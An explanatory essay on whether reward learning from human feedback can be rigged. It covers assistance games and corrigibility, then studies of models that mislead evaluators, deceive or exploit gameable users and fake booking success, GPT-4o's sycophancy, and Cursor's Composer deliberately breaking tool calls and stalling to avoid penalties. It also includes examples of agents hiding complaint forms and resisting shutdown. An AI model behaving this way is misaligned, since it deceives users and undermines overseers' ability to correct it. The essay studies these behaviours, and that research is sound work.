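Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. In the standard form, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to $y_2$ for the input $x$ is

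$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Designers then train the language model to produce outputs that $r$ scores highly.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "offline RLHF" for the case where all the comparisons come from a data set that exists before the RLHF training begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar case, where the designer supplies pairs of recorded partial trajectories with a choice between the two in each pair, and the agent optimises a proxy reward function inferred from these choices.

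Nothing the system does during training can change a reward function of this kind, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The system can still exploit mistakes in the reward model, and it can manipulate people if the model rewards the result, as with the agent that counts its teacher's smiles. It can also cause the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a user's present preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

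Freezing the reward model also doesn't stop learning inside a conversation. Suppose the frozen model scores whole conversations, giving 10 for brief answers to a user who has said "brief" and 1 for detailed answers to a user who has said "detailed". The assistant trained on it can still get 8.2 by asking the leading question and 5.5 by asking the neutral one, as before. Formally there is nothing left to rig, because the reward model is a single compound reward function, like the one that rewarded the child for hearing "banker". But the designers wanted the assistant to find out what users want, and in that sense they have built the face-value process into the reward. To count such a scheme as safe from rigging, they would have to check both when training on comparisons stopped and how the reward model uses users' replies.

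### Repeated rounds

Many designers use online RLHF, in which they keep collecting comparisons during training, so the language model's behaviour affects the data for the next reward model. If the new data come from leading questions, 80% of users appear to prefer brief answers, rather than 50%. Under the formula above, a reward model fitted to these choices gives a brief answer a reward ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than a detailed one. With neutral questions, the two rewards would be equal.

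This makes the sequence of rounds riggable. Whether training rewards rigging depends on which rounds' rewards are counted together. Suppose the assistant asks its question and gives one answer today, and the designers update the reward model overnight. A brief answer today is worth 5 because the reward model is evenly split. Tomorrow's answer is worth 8.2 on average if today's question was leading and 5.5 if it was neutral.

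| Question asked today | Score if only today counts | Score if both days count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 5 | 13.2 |
| Neutral | 5 | 10.5 |

If designers train each round only on its own reward model, the leading question gets no extra reward. The bias in the data can still build up by accident, but training doesn't favour it. The incentive to ask it appears once a score covers several rounds, each judged by its own reward model. Designers could also create this incentive by keeping whichever version of the assistant had done best over several updates.

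To choose which outputs people would compare, the original method trained several reward models and picked the comparisons on which they disagreed most. This protects against rigging because a question's score depends on how uncertain the models are and is the same whichever answer people give. The method would still select a badly worded question if its answer were very uncertain.

### Live ratings

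Some systems skip the reward model and train directly on ratings that people give while watching the agent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on a method with two phases. While a person is watching, the agent learns from their ratings combined with rewards from the environment. After the person leaves, a model fitted to their ratings provides the ratings instead.

During the first phase, all three conditions for rigging can hold: the reward is whatever the person will say, the agent may train on total reward over many steps, and its current actions can affect later ratings. Carroll and colleagues put recommender systems that learn from clicks in the same class, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment, which earlier recommendations helped shape. In the second phase, the reward function is fixed and retains any influence the agent already had on it.

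*Pref-GUIDE* addresses a different problem, that people rate inconsistently. For example, someone supervising a search may reward exploring at first and penalise it later, once they expect the agent to head for the target. The method converts each person's ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time, which should cancel out slow changes in how generous the person is. It wouldn't remove the agent's influence if the agent had changed what the person likes, because both ratings in a comparison would reflect the change.

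A short horizon also doesn't help if people give their ratings after they have been influenced. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF training of language models to judging by a person's *final* view, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters its reader, sounds authoritative or hides information can win over the person who is about to judge it, so the influence and the reward fall within a single step.

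### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a machine both try to maximise the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The machine has a prior over the possible reward functions and updates it as the human acts. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a babysitting robot that is about to take the children to the park. Their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. The robot had thought she wanted them to go, but her reaction is evidence that she doesn't, so it stays.

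To draw such conclusions, the machine needs to know how people with different wishes would behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, where the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's whole policy and not only on the action it observes. In the example of the leading question, the relevant part of that policy is the 60%, which describes how users who want detail answer when asked in that way. Without it, the assistant can't tell how strong the answer "brief" is as evidence of what the user wants.

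| Scheme | Counts later reward function? | Reaches past next update? | Feedback depends on behaviour without correction? | Reason to rig? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fixed in advance | No | No | No | No |
| Repeated rounds, each scored separately | No | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated rounds, scored together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live ratings, added up over a session | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
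| Assistance game, solved for its own prior | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the last row is disputed. Commenting on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Rohin Shah, then preparing a paper on assistance games, distinguished two designs. In one, a fixed rule estimates what the human wants from what happens, and a separate controller acts to score well by that estimate. Shah agreed that the controller would trick the estimator if it could. In the other, a single system maximises expected reward under its prior, so its beliefs about a fixed reward function must obey conservation of expected evidence. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) quotes him as saying that a policy that rigs the learning process breaks this rule and "so can't be optimal".

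Shah didn't claim that such a system would learn the right thing. If its model of people is wrong, it might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, and conclude that they do when they ask for more, but it wouldn't give them heroin *in order to* reach that conclusion.

Armstrong replied that a process can look like a prior with an update rule and still be riggable. His example is an agent that starts with equal probabilities for cake and death and then believes whatever its programmer says, just as the face-value assistant does. He also repeated his argument about compound reward functions, which can lead an agent to force heroin on people without having rigged anything.

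Shah accepted that compound reward functions are a problem, but a different one from rigging. His claim was only about rigging relative to the assistance game's own prior. Armstrong then acknowledged that he had misread Shah, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things the agent cannot influence. They therefore agree on the mathematics, since Armstrong's proof that an uninfluenceable process is unriggable amounts to Shah's point. They still disagree about how reassuring this is when nobody can write down a correct model of how people's behaviour depends on their wishes.

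### When the model of the human is wrong

The discussion under Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, had already addressed that question. CIRL is another name for assistance games, and IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning. The post argued that these methods model human beings only crudely, which should lead an agent to manipulate people into confirming a reward function that is easy to maximise.

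Paul Christiano wrote that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaves as Armstrong feared. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that people are perfectly reliable, and that it could easily make someone say they like death. It has a reason to influence what people say only if it recognises that it can, but then it won't be persuaded by the result. To build such an agent, designers would have to specify directly how it updates on what it hears, or else use a model in which its actions cause people's preferences.

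In an example by the researcher Jessica Taylor, an agent assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin and 60% to the person disliking it. Giving the person heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they dislike it. The agent assumes that people report their liking correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the agent would learn just as much without giving it, so it doesn't. It wrongly predicts that a person who had been given heroin would probably still say they dislike it.

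Taylor then tried to reconstruct what Armstrong had in mind. In her version, the agent uses one model, $P$, to predict what people will do, and another, $Q$, to infer what they want. $P$ correctly predicts that people will ask for more heroin once they have had some. Under $Q$, however, people's requests are accurate reports of what they want. For each action, the agent averages $Q$'s estimate of how good the result is over the behaviour that $P$ predicts, then chooses the action with the highest average. Taylor objected that no one she knew of had proposed this as a way to learn human values.

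The earlier example of the leading question shows what the second model does. The question actually gets "brief" from 60% of users who want detail, but suppose the designers believe the figure is 20%.

| Figure used to predict answers | Figure used to interpret them | Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 20% | 6.9 | 5.5 |
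| 60% | 0% (face value) | 8.2 | 5.5 |

An assistant that uses the wrong figure for both purposes still prefers the neutral question, as Christiano and Shah would expect. If something else led it to ask the leading question, it would wrongly raise its probability for "brief" to 0.67 on average instead of keeping it at 0.5. An assistant has a motive to ask the leading question when it predicts people better than it interprets them.

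Armstrong said Taylor's reconstruction wasn't what he meant. The agent he had in mind would assume that people are always rational, and would explain their requests for more heroin with a compound reward function. This agent's beliefs are consistent, so it isn't rigging by any definition.

Christiano argued that keeping two models was an odd architecture, and that if $Q$ is a bad predictor, the system will perform badly whatever designers add to it. This seems right about the theory of assistance games. It is less reassuring about systems trained by RLHF, which do have a separate estimator, the reward model, and a controller trained against it. A language model that learns from many conversations may learn to predict how people respond to a leading question much better than its reward model accounts for. In a single round, it can only exploit the current reward model, but if its training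 covers several rounds, the third row applies.

An assistant that learns its figures from experience might avoid the mismatch, but only if it can find the cause. Suppose it asks many users the leading question and 80% answer "brief". If its designers have fixed the figure at 20%, it must conclude that 75% of users want brief answers. It then predicts users' answers perfectly but is still wrong about what they want.

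Learning to assist from scratch is harder than playing a known game well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant and a human who play over many rounds. The assistant sees the human's action and the resulting reward, but never the preference behind them, so unlike the human, it can't work out what another response would have earned. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting. Shah's argument, by contrast, concerns a policy that is already optimal for a known prior.

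### Correcting a system while it runs

A person who notices the mistake about brief answers will want to fix it. Armstrong and colleagues claim, without proof, that this almost certainly makes a learning process riggable, but an example shows why. Suppose the assistant has concluded that its user wants brief answers, worth 10. If the user complains, a supervisor changes the assistant's reward function to the one for detailed answers, worth 1. If the assistant doesn't interfere, 40% of users complain, so it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If it hides the complaint form, it expects 10.

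This process would be unriggable only if the assistant's behavior didn't affect the chance of a correction. But people correct a system because of what they see it do, so corrections that didn't depend on its behavior would be of little use.

The alternative is to treat a complaint as evidence about a wish the user already had. The process can then be uninfluenceable, because users supply data and nobody changes the rule for interpreting it. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore an update it judges uninformative, and that it may misjudge if its model of the user is wrong. The babysitting robot obeys the mother because it is still unsure what she wants. If it had already learnt all it thought it could from her, it would learn nothing new from her screams, and it might take the children to the park. This is the problem of fully updated deference named in the title of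 Astral Codex Ten's piece.

Anyone who wants a correctable system must therefore either settle the learning process in advance, including its account of human error, and lose the ability to overrule it, or keep that ability and accept a riggable process. If they accept a riggable process, leaving the system's objective unchanged would be unwise. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that simply maximises expected reward will resist being switched off whenever it expects more reward from continuing. It will also rewire its reward signal if it can set it higher than any genuine reward.

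Designers can instead leave the process riggable and change the objective so the system gains nothing by rigging it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of their designs. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if nobody will replace that process. If the assistant plans this way, it expects 10 whether or not it hides the complaint form, so it has no reason to hide the form or to keep it working. People can then replace a process that has gone wrong, if necessary with one that just returns the reward function they last entered.

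Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts updates. The system predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could also prevent updates without losing reward, then pursues that predicted reward one step at a time. Because the prediction already assumes that no update will happen, preventing one adds nothing to it. Hudson proves that such goals give optimal performance among correctable goals and encourage the agent to let people override it mid-action. Experiments in gridworlds, and with language models given the goal in a prompt, produced the intended behaviour. The method relies on the short horizon and on predictions about a hypothetical situation that the system may rarely or never encounter.

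### Tolerating some rigging

Armstrong and colleagues end by asking whether there might be compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify at run time. A natural measure is their "algebraic obstruction", the difference between the expected reward functions under two policies. For the leading and neutral questions, with answers taken at face value, it is

$$D = (0.8 R_{\text{brief}} + 0.2 R_{\text{detailed}}) - (0.5 R_{\text{brief}} + 0.5 R_{\text{detailed}}) = 0.3\,(R_{\text{brief}} - R_{\text{detailed}})$$

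Success is worth 9 more under the first reward function than under the second, so the assistant gains 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 by leading. A penalty above 2.7 would stop it from leading. If designers limited the shift in probability to 0.05, the gain would be at most 0.45, and a penalty above 0.45 would be enough.

Limiting how far probabilities can shift does little by itself if the stakes are large. If brief answers were worth 1,000 instead of 10, a shift of 0.05 would gain the assistant about 50. Small shifts can also add up over many questions.

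*Constructive Alignment* proposes two limits on influence that would deal with this accumulation: a maximum shift at any single step and a budget for the total. It applies them to changes in what people want, so a leading question that altered only what users said would use none of the budget, even though it would rig the learning process. A good tutor might use a lot of the budget. The paper therefore lets the baseline vary with the context, so that designers could compare a teaching system with a human tutor rather than with no teaching.

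The measure $D$ has the same weakness as unriggability, because it compares only averages. Suppose a question were so confusing that every user gave the opposite of the answer they meant. Half of them would still say "brief", so $D$ would be zero, but an assistant that followed their answers would give every user the opposite of what they wanted.

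## What has training on live human feedback shown?

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings may start to flatter them and earn higher ratings for it. This is a real problem, but it isn't yet rigging. Experiments and incidents with language models could establish any of three things:

- **Changed feedback.** The system's behaviour led people to give better ratings than its answers deserved.
- **Changed reward function.** The system's behaviour altered the reward function that developers later learnt from the feedback.
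- **Trained influence.** Training rewarded the system for altering that later reward function.

The incentive Armstrong and colleagues describe is influence learned through training. A system can change the feedback by exploiting a fixed reward function, and it can also change a later reward function by accident.

### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

RLHF might make a model better at a task, or only better at convincing people that it has done the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to distinguish these outcomes using tasks with known answers. One model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

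For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest automatic tests, which imitate the checks people tend to write. After training, 35 evaluators from a freelancing site had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

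| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

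The models' correctness barely improved. It did improve when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, and wrong answers then misled people far less often.

Even at face value, this is evidence only that feedback changed. The reward functions were fixed before training began, and training never used the evaluators' judgements, so the models had no reward-learning process to rig.

The result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which left about 86–88% of the examples without the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly,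 and the reward models could only reward it for sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full stories, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had ended near 50%. When they removed the full stories, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its reward rose. The original finding therefore seems to depend on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text.

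The original study's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text of the story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, which the reward models lacked. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two set-ups, though they found that the code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the feedback.

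### Chatbots that learn whom to exploit

Unlike a chatbot rated by annotators, one rated by its users has some information about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users rated replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these, and collected new conversations with the updated version.

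The chatbot started as a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, and at first it behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds of training, it had learnt to encourage drinking, theft or violence in users who wanted approval for them. A booking assistant learnt to claim that a booking had gone through when its software had returned an error that the user couldn't see. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same kinds of behaviour.

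Most real users probably wouldn't reward a therapist for endorsing theft, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learnt to give them harmful replies and everyone else appropriate ones.

The chatbot could identify gameable users from almost any clue. In one test, they differed from other users only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learnt to treat red as a sign that a user was gameable. In another, all users' opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

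In all these cases, training selected for behaviour that changed users' feedback, but the users' rule for giving ratings stayed the same from round to round. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback *gaming*" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects on users, such as a change in their values.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Real users' ratings contributed to a similar failure in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over two days. The model turned out to be sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

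OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, and has given no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

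The trial is evidence that feedback changed, but it's harder to say whether the model's behaviour changed a later reward function. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so ratings of one version could have shaped the next. However, in its account, OpenAI doesn't specify which version's answers the users had rated.

Nor does the incident require any steering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a fixed bias in the raters is enough. They analyse an idealised form of RLHF, in which the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

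$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the learnt reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward model gives a reward of 1 to any answer that agrees and 0 to any answer that corrects it. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 3$. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training will agree about 3% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 17% at $\beta = 3$.

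Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. This gap can arise when the people comparing answers favour agreement and the reward model learns that preference from them. In their experiments, such gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. So an increase in sycophancy after training isn't by itself a sign of rigging, because the raters may already have had the bias.

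### New versions every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, updates some of its models far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Rolling out each new version and gathering data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In a simplified version of its reward, Tab earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion is worth

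$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so Tab should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming that Tab had the same number of opportunities. The higher rate came from holding back suggestions that people would have rejected, which is what Cursor wanted.

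The same freedom to avoid bad feedback caused trouble in Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, wrote in March 2026 that they could release a new version as often as every five hours, after turning users' responses into rewards. In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also found two ways to escape penalties:

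- **Broken tool calls.** Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. The developers had been throwing away examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learnt to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.
- **Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learnt to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

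The developers started counting broken tool calls as failures. They noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and adjusted the reward function to stop the decline.

Composer's behaviour therefore changed its later reward function, but only because people saw what it was doing and corrected it. Armstrong and colleagues expect this kind of run-time correction to make a learning process riggable. Jackson and colleagues report nothing to suggest that training rewarded Composer for influencing the corrections. But a system scored over several rounds of correction would have a reason to keep its exploits too small for the monitoring to catch.

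### Teaching a reward model to like a word

In the Composer case, developers changed the reward function by hand. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that a model's outputs can also automatically change what a reward model learns. They fine-tuned a language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with a mixture of good answers that mention "AI" and poor answers that don't.

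They then collected comparisons in the usual way. The model gave four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When people made the comparisons, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

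A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons learnt to score answers higher when they contained the word "AI". Hahm and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new pairs of answers that were similar except that one mentioned "AI". The reward model scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs, and those answers averaged 5.84, against 5.23 for the answers without it. GPT-4.1 preferred the answer *without* the word in 79.4% of similar pairs. Its preferences hadn't changed, but the reward model learnt the opposite preference because of the answers that the language model had put forward for comparison.

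Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. The same approach amplified nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation, when the researchers drew several answers and kept the one with the highest reward.

Only part of this amplification is due to the altered reward function. When Hahm and colleagues selected answers with outside reward models that had no bias towards the word, its frequency still rose, because the answers containing it were better. The matched-pair comparison is more convincing evidence that the reward function changed.

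None of these studies measures riggability directly. To do that, researchers would collect feedback under two policies, fit a reward model to each set, and compare the results. But the figures from Hahm and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Suppose a second policy had offered GPT-4.1 only matched pairs. Under the logistic formula that reward models use for comparisons, its 79.4% preference implies a reward for the word of

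$$\ln\frac{0.206}{0.794} \approx -1.35$$

The policy they actually used produced a reward of 5.84 − 5.23 = 0.61. The difference between the two policies is about 1.96, enough to turn an even choice between two answers into an 88% preference for one. The exact size means little, because the calculation combines two different sets of pairs and assumes that the formula fits the judge, but the two policies would clearly push use of the word in opposite directions.

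The experiment still doesn't show that a model can learn from reward to influence its reward model. The researchers gave the model its habit by fine-tuning it on examples, and they didn't reward it for the habit's effect on the reward model.

### Was any system trained to change its later reward?

| Case | Who or what supplied the feedback | Updates | Changed feedback? | Changed reward function? | Trained influence? |
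|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Earlier human judgements, simple tests | Reward fixed throughout | Reported, but disputed | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | A new chatbot each round, with the same rating rule | Yes | Arguably, within one conversation | Arguably, within one conversation |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT users, among other signals | Five major updates in about a year | Yes | Unknown | No evidence |
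| Cursor's Composer | Cursor users | As often as every five hours | Yes | Yes, through developers' corrections | No evidence |
| Hahm and colleagues | GPT-4.1, with a check against people | One main round | Yes | Yes | No |

The debatable case is Williams and colleagues' advice setting, in which a simulated user asks a chatbot whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. Whether the user goes ahead depends on the chatbot's reply. Users who go ahead enjoy it, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The score covered the whole conversation, so training rewarded the early reply for its effect on later ratings. The chatbot learnt to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

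Whether this is rigging depends on how the user's ratings are described. If the user always had a rule of rating the chatbot higher after a pleasant experience, the chatbot exploited that rule. If smoking changed what the user valued, training taught the chatbot to change the reward function that would score its next reply. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics allows either description, but find the first description more natural. They also call the setting unrealistic, because the simulation made harmful choices turn out pleasantly.

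They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, because a chatbot should have more to gain from influencing its user over a longer horizon. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. However, training was unstable in the longer conversations, and they attributed the result to a weak training method, so it is poor evidence against the theory.

### Attempts to fix the problem

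Williams and colleagues mixed standard examples of helpful and harmless behaviour into each round of training, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these made up 75% of the data. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, but those tests had often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same on them as the original.

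Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, and none was clearly the best. Some chatbots still became consistently harmful after training only on the borderline examples that the filter let through. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. This was harder for the filter to detect.

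Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar detector had almost perfectly identified the faulty programs of a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than guessing on the models trained with ordinary RLHF.

Hahm and colleagues tried repeated rounds of RLHF and reward models designed to resist misleading data. Neither solved the problem without making the answers worse. They also propose checking whether a model's biased answers are consistently better than its unbiased ones, which is the pattern that causes the problem. This check could warn developers about a suspicious model, but it doesn't repair the reward function.

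Shapira and colleagues instead derive the smallest penalty for agreement that prevents training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, where agreeing earns 1 more than correcting, subtracting 1 from every agreeing answer leaves the model agreeing as often as it did before training. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there, and applying it requires someone who can recognise which answers agree with a false belief.

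The most successful repairs corrected a specific flaw in how developers produced or interpreted the feedback, but someone had to find the flaw first. Chandna and colleagues gave the model and its reward model the full story, and accuracy rose. Cursor's developers started counting the broken tool calls they had been discarding.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o incident by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let poor behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings look good. It also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should make flattery less rewarding if people tire of it. But rewarding a model for how satisfied its users are months later also gives it more incentive to change what satisfies them.
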